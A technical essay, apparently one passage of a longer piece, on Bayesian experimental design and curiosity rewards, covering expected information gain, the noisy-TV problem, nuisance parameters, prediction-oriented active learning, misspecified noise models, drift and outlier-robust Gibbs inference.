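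The last step of the published proof is informal. It subtracts the entropy of a fully concentrated posterior from itself, but for a continuous unknown that entropy is minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. We can check the Gaussian case directly with the stone example, where $\tfrac12 \log(1 + v/s^2)$ tends to zero as $v$ does.

Caron and colleagues conclude that if an agent also has a task, curiosity stops distorting its decisions about that task as the bonus disappears. This is because the agent's estimate of how much reward each state leads to converges to what it would be without the bonus.

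The speed depends on how hard $f$ is to learn. Caron and colleagues give the rate

$$n^{-1/(2 + p/\alpha)},$$

where $p$ is the number of dimensions in the state and action together and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of $f$. The result assumes a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over functions, with its smoothness matched to that of $f$. If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 2, halving this quantity takes eight times as much data. If $p$ is 20, it takes 4,096 times as much. The gain can fall faster than the formula indicates. For a function of unlimited smoothness the formula gives $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the gain from weighing the stone falls roughly as $1/(2n)$.

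This rate applies to observations collected without regard to what the agent has learned so far, whereas a curious agent chooses where to look. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, had already analysed that choice for models with a limited set of parameters. An agent that always picks the most informative input still converges on the true parameters if

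- the prior does not exclude them;
- the likelihood varies smoothly with the parameters; and
- for any wrong setting of the parameters, some input can expose the error.

Overall, the resulting estimates are at least as precise as those from randomly chosen inputs. Paninski found that convergence on the truth was the hard part to prove, and he gives examples of failure to show that the conditions matter.

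Caron and colleagues' theorem covers only constant noise, so they studied noise that varies with the state by experiment. They used Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one version, they made the car's motion noisier at high speed and near the valley floor. The agent's model was an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicted the next state and how widely it would vary. When the agent moved at random, its EIG fell towards zero in both versions, but prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero.

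They then let the agent plan ahead using its model, with one of the two scores as its curiosity reward. The table shows how many of 20 runs reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

| Noise | Rewarded for EIG | Rewarded for predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | 17 | 10 |
| Varies by state | 18 | 8 |

The second row is what the theory predicts. The first is more surprising, since the two scores should differ only by a constant when the noise is the same everywhere. Caron and colleagues point to approximation errors in the ensemble, which disturb the entropy score even when the noise is constant. Planning also mattered a great deal. With constant noise, an agent that did not plan and received the EIG bonus only after each step never reached the goal.

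### What the guarantee needs

The promise that noise will stop paying depends on four properties of the model and its updates:

- The true process lies within the model. Otherwise the posterior has no correct hypothesis to settle on.
- The unknowns are fixed. If the stone were slowly gaining or losing water, $v$ would stop shrinking at some level above zero and the agent would go on earning.
- The posterior is the one that Bayes' rule gives. An approximate posterior may keep moving after the exact one would have settled.
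- The model represents noise as noise, so the randomness of individual outcomes belongs to the likelihood and does not appear among the unknowns.

An agent can lack the last of these properties and still predict as well as anyone could.

### Random bits that pay for ever

Suppose a screen shows a new bit every second, and each bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. One agent models the screen as a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias. Another assumes that all the bits are fixed in advance. Each of its hypotheses is one complete, infinite sequence of bits, and its prior is uniform over these sequences, so every possible opening of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$.

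Before each bit, the agent with the sequence hypotheses puts half of its remaining probability on sequences that continue with 0 and half on sequences that continue with 1. The bit eliminates one half, which gives a Bayesian surprise of exactly 1 bit. The same happens with every later bit, and the agent never runs out of sequences to eliminate.

The reward fades for the agent with the unknown bias. The table gives the EIG of the next bit after the screen has shown equal numbers of zeros and ones.

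| Bits seen so far | EIG with sequence hypotheses | EIG with an unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.279 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

The difference arises because every sequence hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, so the EIG equals the predictive entropy, as with the coin that has two heads or two tails. Rewarding this agent for EIG is therefore the same as rewarding it for Shannon surprise, and the agent has the same noisy-TV failure.

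The agent updates exactly by Bayes' rule, and its model includes the fixed sequence that the screen will show. Caron and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because the prior gives zero probability to any single infinite sequence and the divergence between two different deterministic sequences is infinite, so no neighbourhood of the true sequence has positive prior probability.

Better tests of the agent's forecasts would not reveal the problem either. Another agent, certain that the screen behaves like a fair coin, would give every string of $n$ bits a probability of $2^{-n}$, exactly as the agent with the sequence hypotheses does. No amount of data could therefore favour one agent's forecasts over the other's. Yet the agent that is certain of a fair coin expects to gain no information from the next bit, while the agent with the sequence hypotheses expects to gain one full bit of information.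 EIG depends on how a model divides its uncertainty between the unknowns and the likelihood, which its predictions alone do not determine.

### Where noise ends and ignorance begins

Banning such hypotheses would be a mistake. Suppose the screen repeated a fixed pattern of 20 bits. An agent whose hypotheses were all the possible 20-bit patterns would earn 1 bit per second for 20 seconds and then nothing, because it could now predict the screen perfectly. An agent that considered only biases would never learn to predict it.

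Whether something counts as noise or ignorance depends on the model, but data can help to settle the question if the model includes both possibilities. Suppose an agent gives probability one half to a fair coin and spreads the other half evenly over the repeating 20-bit patterns. Each of the first 20 bits then has an EIG of 0.5 bits. From the 21st bit onwards, the one remaining pattern predicts each bit with certainty. If the screen is really random, each new bit has an even chance of refuting that pattern, after which the agent earns nothing more. In this case, considering the possibility of a pattern keeps the agent at the screen for a little over 20 seconds.

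The total reward the agent can expect from the patterns is limited because the list of patterns is finite. Over any series of experiments, the expected total of the agent's information gains cannot exceed the entropy of its prior over the unknowns. This limit is 20 bits for the 20-bit patterns alone, and 0.693 nats for the two types of box in the background section. Infinite sequences have no such limit, and neither do continuous unknowns such as the weight, although noise in the readings slows the gains for continuous unknowns. A designer can often calculate the most total reward to expect from a source before running any experiments.

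An experiment can supply information without limit and still be useful. Paninski considers an observer who detects every stimulus above some threshold and none below it. The best experiment is to test the middle of the range in which the threshold may still lie. Each answer halves that range and yields 1 bit, and this can continue indefinitely. Each bit locates the threshold more precisely, which improves predictions about many other stimuli. A bit from the random screen improves no other prediction, yet the two experiments have the same EIG about the unknowns. To distinguish them, a designer has to specify what the information should be about.

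### Choosing what to learn about

In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, the physicist David MacKay (1992) derived different criteria for different aims. An investigator who wants to learn a model's parameters uses the total information gain, the EIG about all the parameters together. One who wants good predictions at certain points uses the average gain about the predictions at those points, and one who wants to know which of two models is right uses the gain about that question. All three criteria depend on the hypothesis space being correct, and MacKay thought this dependence might be their main weakness.

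The aims can conflict. In *Optimizing the classification of observers into distinct and diverse categories*, the psychologist Nicolaas Prins studied tests for deciding which of two populations a person belongs to. Choosing stimuli for that purpose improved classification but increased the errors in the estimates of each person's sensitivity.

### Nuisance parameters that attract experiments

Total information gain rewards learning about nuisance parameters too. Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. An experiment has a dial $d$ between 0 and 1 and produces two readings:

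$$y_1 = d\,\theta + \varepsilon_1, \qquad y_2 = (1-d)\,\eta + \varepsilon_2.$$

The investigator wants to know $\theta$, and $\eta$ is a nuisance parameter. Both have prior variance 1, and each reading has noise variance $\sigma^2$. The EIG about $\theta$ alone is $\tfrac12\log(1 + d^2/\sigma^2)$, which is highest at $d = 1$. The EIG about both unknowns adds the matching term for $\eta$, and Feng and Marzouk report that it peaks at $d = \tfrac12$.

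With a noise variance of 0.01, the two policies compare as follows.

| Dial setting | EIG about both unknowns | EIG about $\theta$ | Variance left in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = \tfrac12$ | 3.26 nats | 1.63 nats | 0.038 |
| $d = 1$ | 2.31 nats | 2.31 nats | 0.010 |

An agent that maximises total information gain thus leaves almost four times as much variance in $\theta$, the only quantity that matters. It can do worse in noisier experiments. The middle setting maximises the total only while the noise variance is below one eighth. Above that, the total has equal peaks at $d = 1$ and $d = 0$, so the agent may choose $d = 0$, where the experiment reveals nothing about $\theta$.

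The remedy is to keep $\eta$ in the agent's beliefs but leave it out of the score. The EIG about $\theta$ becomes

$$\mathrm{EIG}_\theta(\xi) = H[p(y \mid \xi)] - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, H[p(y \mid \theta, \xi)],$$

where $p(y \mid \theta, \xi)$ now averages over everything the agent considers possible for $\eta$. Scatter that comes from not knowing $\eta$ therefore enters the subtracted term, alongside the irreducible noise. The agent still learns about $\eta$, but it earns nothing for doing so unless this also tells it something about $\theta$.

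Prins applied this idea to psychophysics, the measurement of how perception depends on a physical stimulus. In a typical experiment, researchers show a person stimuli of varying strength and fit a curve to the proportion of correct answers. The curve has a slope and a threshold, the stimulus strength at which performance reaches a chosen level. It also has a lapse rate, which is how often the person gets even the easiest stimuli wrong, for instance through inattention. Researchers usually want to know the threshold and perhaps the slope.

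The lapse rate is a nuisance parameter, but assuming a wrong fixed value for it can significantly bias the estimates of threshold and slope. Prins reports that choosing stimuli to learn the lapse rate for its own sake, however, wastes many trials. The trials that reveal most about lapses use stimuli so strong that a lapse is almost the only possible reason for an error. In effect, a reward for information about the lapse rate favors trials with little to observe but noise. The reward fades as the estimate improves, but these trials can use up much of a short experiment.

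In 2013 Prins proposed the psi-marginal method, which modifies the earlier psi method. It keeps a joint posterior that includes the lapse rate but chooses each stimulus to reduce uncertainty about threshold and slope only. It still presents very strong stimuli when they best reduce that uncertainty. In a further simulation, Prins also treated the slope as a nuisance parameter. The method then placed its stimuli differently and estimated the threshold more precisely and the slope less precisely. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* lets the user mark each of the curve's four parameters as of primary interest, a nuisance or fixed. The fourth parameter is the guess rate, the proportion of answers a person would get right by guessing.

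Leaving nuisance parameters out of the score has a drawback for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent weighs a stone on a scale with an unknown offset, so the scale shows the weight plus the offset. The weight and offset each have a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. Reading the empty scale first reveals the offset but gains nothing about the weight, because there is no weighing to correct yet. Weighing the stone first gains 0.34 nats, and reading the empty scale then adds 1.62 nats. Here, the agent can still calibrate second. If calibration were possible only at the start, an agent that scores one experiment at a time would skip it.

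### Information that improves predictions

Designers of many learning systems want accurate predictions and don't care about any individual parameter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how far this aim can diverge from learning the parameters. The paper is about active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that someone should label for it. The usual score in this field is the EIG about the model's parameters, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

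In one of their examples, the unknown is a flexible curve, each measurement has a noise variance of 1, and the agent needs to predict the curve only between 0 and 1. It measures at the points $M, 2M, 3M, \ldots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the total information about the curve goes to infinity, while the information about the stretch between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

The stone example explains the size of the first total. In this model, the heights of the curve at widely separated points are almost independent, and each has a prior variance of 1. Every measurement is therefore like the first weighing of a new stone and earns 0.35 nats. The agent learns something true about the curve each time, so it is not just watching noise. But as with the noisy television, it can keep collecting reward without getting any better at what its designer wanted.

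Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a score that they call expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It asks how much the outcome $y$ of a candidate experiment $\xi$ would reveal about the outcome $y_*$ of another experiment $\xi_*$, drawn at random from those the agent will need to predict:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi_*}\bigl[\, I(y;\, y_* \mid \xi, \xi_*) \,\bigr],$$

where $I$ is mutual information. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) identifies the idea with MacKay's average gain about chosen predictions. Bickford Smith and colleagues draw one distinction, which is that MacKay used a fixed set of points and they average over a distribution.

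EPIG depends only on the agent's joint predictions for pairs of outcomes, not on how the model divides its uncertainty between the unknowns and the likelihood. This solves the problem with the random screen. An agent with the sequence hypotheses treats the next bit and any later bit as independent, so the mutual information between them is zero. It is also zero for the agent that is certain the coin is fair. For the agent with the unknown bias, the first bit gives 0.08 bits of information about the second, compared with 0.28 bits about the bias itself. Tests of the observer's threshold do earn a reward, which declines as detection remains in doubt for fewer stimuli.

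Experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues support the concern about irrelevant information. In one experiment, the program had to learn the boundary between two classes of points in a plane. It could request 50 labels from a pool of 100,000 points, and the researchers repeated the test 100 times. BALD tended to choose points at the far edges of the plane and produced much less accurate predictions than random selection did. Enlarging the pool made BALD perform even worse, because a larger pool contains more extreme points, while EPIG did not have these problems.

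Other tests used three versions of a handwritten-digit task, with 300 labels and 20 repetitions. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection in all three. Its lead over BALD was largest when the program only had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. On telescope, satellite and speech data, EPIG beat BALD in some cases and roughly matched it in others. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) was a follow-up that used models that had also learned from unlabelled data. EPIG again beat random selection in cases where BALD did not.

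The neural networks in these tests had only approximate posteriors, so some of BALD's poor results may be due to the approximation rather than the target. But the flexible curve example shows that the target can cause poor results even when the calculation is exact.

EPIG takes more computation than BALD in classification problems because it considers pairs of outcomes. The designer must also describe the predictions that will matter. In the digit experiments, drawing the target examples from the unlabelled pool worked well even when the pool did not match the task. An agent exploring an unfamiliar building has no such pool, and the rooms it will need to predict depend on tasks it has not yet received.

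## Writing the noise model: wrong variance, uneven noise, drift and outliers

The noise model is the part of the likelihood that describes how outcomes scatter when the unknowns are fixed. In the stone example it was correct, and the reward for weighing the stone faded. Designers rarely know the noise this accurately. The reward usually still fades if they misjudge the size of the noise, but it does so too early or too late, and the agent may use the wrong instrument in the meantime. The reward never fades if the agent mistakes noise for change in the thing it is measuring.

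### A constant variance that is wrong

Suppose again that an agent weighs a stone and assumes that the scale's readings have a variance of 1. This time the true standard deviation is $r$ times the assumed one. The prior is flat, so the agent starts with no preference for any weight. After $n$ readings, its belief is a Gaussian with variance $1/n$, centred on the average reading $m$. The next reading $y$ then has a Bayesian surprise of

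$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{n\,(y-m)^2}{(n+1)^2} - \frac{1}{n+1} + \ln\frac{n+1}{n}\right].$$

The squared error $(y-m)^2$ averages $r^2(n+1)/n$, so the average Bayesian surprise is

$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{r^2-1}{n+1} + \ln\frac{n+1}{n}\right].$$

The table gives this average in nats.

| Readings so far | True noise half the assumed | Noise correct | True noise three times the assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
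| 1 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.00012 | 0.00050 | 0.0045 |

The middle column also gives the EIG in all three cases, because the agent computes the EIG using the assumed variance. The EIG and the average surprise therefore differ when that variance is wrong, and a designer can use the gap as a warning. With three times the assumed noise, the eleventh reading has an EIG of 0.048 nats but an average surprise of 0.41. The average surprise falls to 0.048 after about 94 readings, instead of 10.

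In the long run, the average surprise is $r^2$ times the EIG. It still fades, but an agent that learns from realised surprise will stay at the noisy scale about nine times as long before the reward drops to a given level. If the noise is smaller than assumed, the agent will leave a good instrument early.

The agent stays overconfident, though, however many readings it takes. With threefold noise, its 95% intervals contain the true weight only 49% of the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result. Under regularity conditions, a posterior from a wrong model still narrows around the value whose predictions are closest to the real process in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the posterior's width no longer matches the real error of the estimate. For the stone, that value is the true weight, so the agent's estimate converges on the right answer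 even though its intervals are too narrow.

Assuming the wrong variance may do more harm in harder problems. *Posterior contraction under misspecification and heteroscedasticity in non-linear inverse problems* (2026) covers agents that infer a hidden cause from noisy measurements. It proves that the posterior still converges to the truth if the relative error in the assumed variances shrinks fast enough as data accumulate. If the assumed variances are always too large, the error can shrink at any rate. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, though they suggest that a designer who has to guess the variances should choose high values.

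The agent can also learn the variance, which takes little data when the error is large. Suppose it considers standard deviations of 1 and 3 equally likely, and the truth is 3. Each reading after the first adds an average of 2.9 nats to the log odds in favour of 3, which multiplies the odds by about 18. Learning the variance also earns the agent a reward. This roughly doubles the EIG of later readings, from $1/(2n)$ to $1/n$, but the EIG still shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. A designer with no interest in the variance can leave it out of the score, as Prins did with the lapse rate.

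### A stress audit of experiment selection

*MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) measured how much a wrong noise scale harms the choice of experiments. A change to a machine learning system has improved its benchmark score, several mechanisms could explain the improvement, and the researcher can run only a few follow-up tests, called probes. Each mechanism predicts a numerical result for each probe.

Guo's selection rule, also called MECHVAR, picks the probe whose predicted results vary most across the mechanisms, with each mechanism weighted by its current probability. If all results have the same Gaussian noise, it ranks probes exactly as a criterion Box and Hill published in 1967 does. It also agrees with EIG when the predicted differences are small compared with the noise. Its main attraction is speed, since with 100 mechanisms and 200 probes it scored every probe in about 10 microseconds, while EIG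 took 58 milliseconds.

In the stress audit, each simulated task had five mechanisms and ten probes, and the agent could run four of the probes. Three of the ten probes separated the mechanisms poorly. The agent's starting probabilities came from noisy evidence, which gave a wrong mechanism an artificial advantage with probability 0.58. The agent always assumed a noise standard deviation of 0.22, while Guo set the true value between half and three times that value. In separate conditions, Guo left the noise unchanged and added random errors to the agent's forecasts of the probe results.

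Two other policies served as comparisons. One chose probes at random. The other, confirmation-first, chose the probe that best separated the current favourite from the average of its rivals. Each condition had 1,250 tasks, in 25 blocks of 50. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent identified the right mechanism.

| Condition | Random | Confirmation-first | EIG | MECHVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
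| Model correct | 95.92 | 99.68 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| True noise 2 times assumed | 86.32 | 97.76 | 99.12 | 99.20 |
| True noise 3 times assumed | 73.84 | 92.08 | 94.24 | 94.72 |
| Forecast errors of 0.5 | 75.28 | 91.12 | 94.08 | 94.32 |
| Forecast errors of 1.0 | 50.32 | 63.84 | 64.64 | 65.36 |

When the actual noise was three times the assumed level, EIG beat random choice by 20 points. Its lead was only 4 points when the model was correct, because random choice was already close to the maximum. Guo found no statistically resolved difference between EIG and MECHVAR in any condition. MECHVAR reliably beat confirmation-first in the two high-noise conditions and with forecast errors of 0.5.

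EIG still worked because the assumed noise was wrong by the same factor for every probe, which hardly affects their ranking. The agent also had the advantage that the true mechanism was always on its list, which is not guaranteed in real research.

Guo counted only whether the mechanism the agent rated most probable was the right one, which doesn't measure whether the agent's confidence was justified. When the true noise is three times the assumed noise, the agent multiplies the log odds from each result by nine, so evidence that should give odds of 2 to 1 gives odds of 512 to 1. If the mechanisms start out equally likely, this doesn't change which one is rated most probable. The audit therefore supports using EIG to pick probes under a wrong noise scale, but it gives no reason to trust the agent's stated confidence.

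Further runs support the same conclusion. With threefold noise, MECHVAR identified the right mechanism in 58.3% of tasks after one probe, 91.9% after four and 95.9% after eight, so extra probes made up for much of the noise. With 12 mechanisms, 24 probes and forecast errors of 0.5, EIG scored 93.3% and random choice 52.3%. Guo also tried five patterns of forecast error, such as a bias shared by all predictions for one probe. EIG beat random choice by 12 to 18 points, with the smallest lead when the errors were heavy-tailed.

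A final test used real models fitted to images of handwritten digits, to which Guo had added two misleading shortcuts. The agent had to disable or scramble parts of the data to identify which of six mechanisms was at work. After one intervention, it identified the correct mechanism in 93% of cases when it chose the intervention by EIG, 89% when it used MECHVAR and 83% when it chose at random. It was right in only 62% of cases when it chose the intervention expected to give the highest accuracy.

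### Instruments with unequal noise

All probes in the main audit were equally noisy, so it had no equivalent of the noisy television. Suppose an agent has two instruments that measure different quantities. Their noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, but the agent assumes 1 for both. Its beliefs about the two quantities have variances of 1 and 2, respectively. The table gives the scores, in nats, for the first reading.

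| Instrument | True noise | EIG the agent computes | Average Bayesian surprise | Correct EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.31 |
| Second | 3 | 0.55 | 1.44 | 0.10 |

The agent prefers the second instrument because it is less certain about the quantity that instrument measures. With the correct noise levels, the first instrument is worth 23 times as much, and the agent would take five readings with it before trying the second. With the wrong noise levels, it starts with the second instrument and then alternates, so it takes half its readings with the noisier one.

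An agent that learns from realised surprise does even worse. The noisy instrument changes the agent's beliefs a lot, while the precise one changes them less than the agent expected, so the noisy one gives more than six times as much reward.

Both rewards still shrink as readings accumulate, because each instrument, taken alone, has a constant noise variance that the model gets wrong. The agent wastes readings, though, and this matters most when it can take only a few. Guo ran a check of this kind, giving each pairing of mechanism and probe its own noise level and comparing MECHVAR's choice of probe with the exact Box-Hill choice. When the noise levels typically differed from the assumed value by about 10%, the two choices agreed in 81% of cases. When they typically differed by a factor of about 1.65, agreement fell to 26%, and in the median case MECHVAR's probe scored 36% below the best one.

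Uneven noise may do more lasting harm when many models are compared on the same data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated regression problems in which the noise was low in one region and high in another, while the models assumed it was equal everywhere. Bayesian inference became inconsistent, meaning that more data did not lead it to the best available model. They attribute this to what they call in-liers, the points from the low-noise region, rather than to outliers. They show the inconsistency only by simulation, although earlier work by Grünwald and Langford proves it in a more artificial setting. If a posterior keeps shifting between models, Bayesian surprise would not be expected to fade, but Grünwald and van Ommen did not study curiosity rewards.

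The remedy is to let the variance depend on the experiment. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) does this for simulations with random output, modelling the output at input $x$ as $f(x)$ plus noise with variance $g(x)$, where both functions are unknown. The logarithm of $g(x)$ has a Gaussian process prior, which keeps the variance positive and lets readings at one input inform the variance estimate at nearby inputs.

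This works if the noise changes smoothly from one input to the next. A television in the corner of a quiet room would break that assumption, and the agent would need several readings at the television itself to learn how noisy that spot is. Some interest in a new source of noise is therefore reasonable. Neural networks can also learn uneven noise, as they did in the Mountain Car experiments by Caron and colleagues.

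### Noise mistaken for drift

So far the agent has assumed, correctly, that the quantity it measures stays the same. Many designers drop that assumption so that an agent can track a quantity that changes. They often use a random walk, in which the quantity moves by a Gaussian step with variance $q$ between readings.

Each step adds $q$ to the variance of the agent's belief, and each reading reduces it. The two effects eventually balance, and the variance just before a reading settles at the positive solution of

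$$v^2 - q\,v - q\,s^2 = 0,$$

where $s^2$ is the noise variance. If $q$ is one tenth of $s^2$, then $v$ settles at $0.37\,s^2$, and the EIG of every further reading is $\tfrac12\log 1.37$, or about 0.16 nats.

If the stone really is gaining and losing water, this reward is correct, since there is always something new to learn about its current weight. But if the weight is constant, the agent gets 0.16 nats per reading from noise, which is between the values of the second and third readings in the previous section's constant-weight model. Over 1,000 readings, the agent expects to gain about 157 nats, compared with 3.5 under the constant-weight model. The average Bayesian surprise is slightly lower than the EIG, at 0.14 nats, because a constant weight produces smaller prediction errors than a drifting one would.

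Assuming very little drift is not much protection. A hundredfold cut in $q$ reduces the permanent reward only about tenfold.

| Drift variance as a share of noise variance | Permanent EIG per reading |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.157 nats |
| 1/100 | 0.050 nats |
| 1/1,000 | 0.016 nats |
| 1/10,000 | 0.005 nats |

The agent could instead estimate the drift from data, but then it has to tell drift from noise. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this problem under the names volatility, for change in the quantity itself, and stochasticity, for noise in the individual outcomes. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the Kalman filter, the exact Bayesian update for a random walk with Gaussian noise. After each outcome, the learner moves its estimate by a fraction of the prediction error. That fraction is the learning rate,

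$$\alpha = \frac{v}{v+s^2},$$

where $v$ includes the latest drift step. Volatility raises the learning rate and stochasticity lowers it. The EIG of the same reading is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\alpha)$, so it rises and falls with the learning rate. An error that makes a learner update too much will also make it overvalue the next observation.

Volatility and stochasticity both make outcomes more variable, so telling them apart requires looking at the order of the outcomes as well as their spread. Volatility, or drift in the underlying quantity, tends to make each outcome resemble the one before it, whereas stochasticity, or noise, weakens that resemblance. Piray and Daw built a learner that uses this difference to estimate both at once. In simulations with low and high levels of each, the learner raised its learning rate when volatility was high and lowered it when stochasticity was high.

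They then disabled the part that estimates stochasticity, so that the learner treated noise as small and constant. The learner attributed noise to volatility, and its learning rate rose in noisier conditions instead of falling.

In the Gaussian case, suppose a curiosity-driven agent fixes the noise standard deviation at 1 and estimates the drift, but the source is actually constant, with noise of standard deviation $r$. After many readings, the best-fitting learning rate $\alpha$ is zero if $r$ is below about 1.41. Above that, it solves $(2-\alpha)^2 = 2r^2(1-\alpha)$.

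| True noise, in units of the assumed | Best-fitting drift variance | Permanent EIG per reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 nats |
| 2 | 4 | 0.88 nats |
| 3 | 14 | 1.38 nats |

This is the full noisy-TV failure, in which the reward never fades and the noisiest source gives the most reward. A wrong fixed variance alone only delayed the fading, but it prevents the fading entirely once the agent can explain excess noise as drift. Learning the noise variance along with the drift solves this in principle, because noise around a constant value, unlike drift, doesn't make successive readings resemble each other beyond their shared average.

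Some people seem to make the same mistake. In Fang and Piray's *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026), 2,532 participants tried to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden, moving bird while wind blew the bags off course. On average, participants raised their learning rate when the bird moved more and lowered it when the wind was stronger. But 349 of them responded normally to the bird and raised their learning rate in strong wind. Fang and Piray call these people stochasticity-blind. Measurement error probably accounts for some of them, even though the classification required a clear response to both the bird and the wind.

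Piray and Daw proposed that anxious people misread noise as change, but the evidence is mixed. The stochasticity-blind group scored higher on symptoms of anxiety and depression than a group with the opposite error, but across the whole sample the response to noise was unrelated to those symptoms. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, more anxious participants were quicker to switch after a loss when noise rose, but only when volatility was low. Fang and Piray's participants could not choose which bird to watch, so their study shows that people can misread noise as change but doesn't test whether they seek noise out.

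### Outliers

A Gaussian noise model assigns almost no probability to readings far from its centre, so an agent that uses one must explain such a reading by moving its estimate. After ten readings of the stone, an agent using the correct variance gets a reward of 4.1 nats from a single glitch ten standard deviations from the average, about 87 times the usual reward.

Glitches stop the average reward from fading only if their variance is not finite. If 1% of readings are off by ten standard deviations in either direction, they roughly double the true variance. This is the wrong-variance case with $r^2 = 2$, so the average reward doubles but still fades. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as Student's t with two or fewer degrees of freedom, have no finite variance. With such noise, the average Bayesian surprise is infinite after any number of readings, although the reward for a typical reading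 still shrinks.

One-sided glitches bias the estimate. If they all pull readings down, the agent becomes more and more certain of a weight that is too low. The reward shrinks just as it would if the estimate were correct, so it can't be used to detect the error.

The oldest remedy for outliers is a likelihood with heavier tails. Jewson reports that Bayesian statisticians have long recommended replacing the Gaussian with Student's t, so that an agent can treat a distant reading as plausible noise. Jewson also cites regression problems in which the tails of Student's t were not heavy enough to ignore outliers, and a distribution with even heavier tails designed for those problems.

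Student's t is equivalent to a Gaussian whose variance is drawn afresh for every reading, and programmers often implement it that way. If the program stores these variances as separate unknowns and the score covers all unknowns, the agent earns a reward for estimating the variance of each new reading. That reward never fades, for the same reason as with the random bits in the previous section. The designer has to average over these variances in the likelihood or leave them out of the score.

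The agent can also weaken the update by raising the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1. For a Gaussian with known variance $s^2$, this gives the same posterior as assuming a variance of $s^2/w$. A power of 1/9 therefore exactly corrects for the scale whose noise is three times what the agent assumed. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* includes a test in which the agent assumed Gaussian noise but the data came from a Student's t distribution. The ordinary posterior was badly overconfident, and powers below 1 improved its calibration. With randomly chosen experiments, a power of 0.056 also reduced the error of the estimates from 0.68 to 0.46. With well-chosen experiments, the error hardly changed, going from 0.257 to 0.247.

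The same power applies to every reading, so a glitch gets as much weight as a good measurement. Jewson adds that a single power cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

### Gibbs inference and the Gibbs EIG

Gibbs inference, or generalised Bayesian inference, replaces the likelihood with a loss function $\ell$ that measures how badly a setting of the unknowns fits an outcome:

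$$\pi(\theta \mid y, \xi) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\bigl(-\omega\,\ell_\theta(\xi, y)\bigr).$$

The learning rate $\omega$ controls how strongly the data change the beliefs. (It is not the $\alpha$ of the Kalman filter.) If the loss is the negative log likelihood, setting $\omega$ to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and any other value gives the powered likelihood just described.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, mainly use a loss that gives less weight to unexpected outcomes. It is built from the slope of the log likelihood at the observed outcome. An outcome at distance $d$ from the predicted centre has its loss multiplied by a factor proportional to

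$$\frac{1}{1 + d^2/c^2},$$

so an outcome at distance $c$ gets half the full weight and one at $3c$ gets a tenth. An earlier method set $c$ from the agent's own predictive uncertainty. With few data, that uncertainty can shrink before the agent has found the right centre, and it then dismisses good readings as outliers. Barlas and colleagues instead start with a large $c$ and reduce it on a fixed schedule.

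They also changed the score to match. The Gibbs EIG is the average divergence from the prior to the Gibbs posterior:

$$\mathrm{GEIG}(\xi) = \int D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\theta \mid y, \xi)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)\, w(y \mid \xi)\, dy,$$

where the weight $w(y \mid \xi)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\omega\ell)$ averaged over the prior. Outcomes that look like contamination thus count for less in the choice of experiment as well as in the update. For the stone, with a powered Gaussian likelihood, the Gibbs EIG is $\tfrac12\log(1+\omega v/s^2)$. If $\omega$ is 1/9, this is the correct EIG for threefold noise.

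The Gibbs EIG is not in general a mutual information, because it contains an extra term that depends on the loss and is unrelated to what the outcome reveals. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* makes a related criticism, that the approach is ad hoc because it does not derive the update and the score from a single account of how the model might be wrong.

Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four problems, with budgets of 5 to 30 experiments. The agent had to fit a straight line, choose when to sample a drug in patients' blood, infer a shopper's preferences, or find two hidden signal sources. In the outlier condition, the researchers subtracted an amount from 30% to 50% of outcomes. In the wrong-noise condition, the noise differed in shape or size from what the agent assumed. The table shows final prediction error, where lower is better. The shopper problem uses a different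 error measure from the others, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Problem | EIG, Bayes' rule | EIG, Gibbs update | Random, Gibbs update | Gibbs EIG, Gibbs update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, outliers | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Drug, outliers | 0.516 | 0.399 | 0.424 | 0.367 |
| Shopper, outliers | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.155 | 0.150 |
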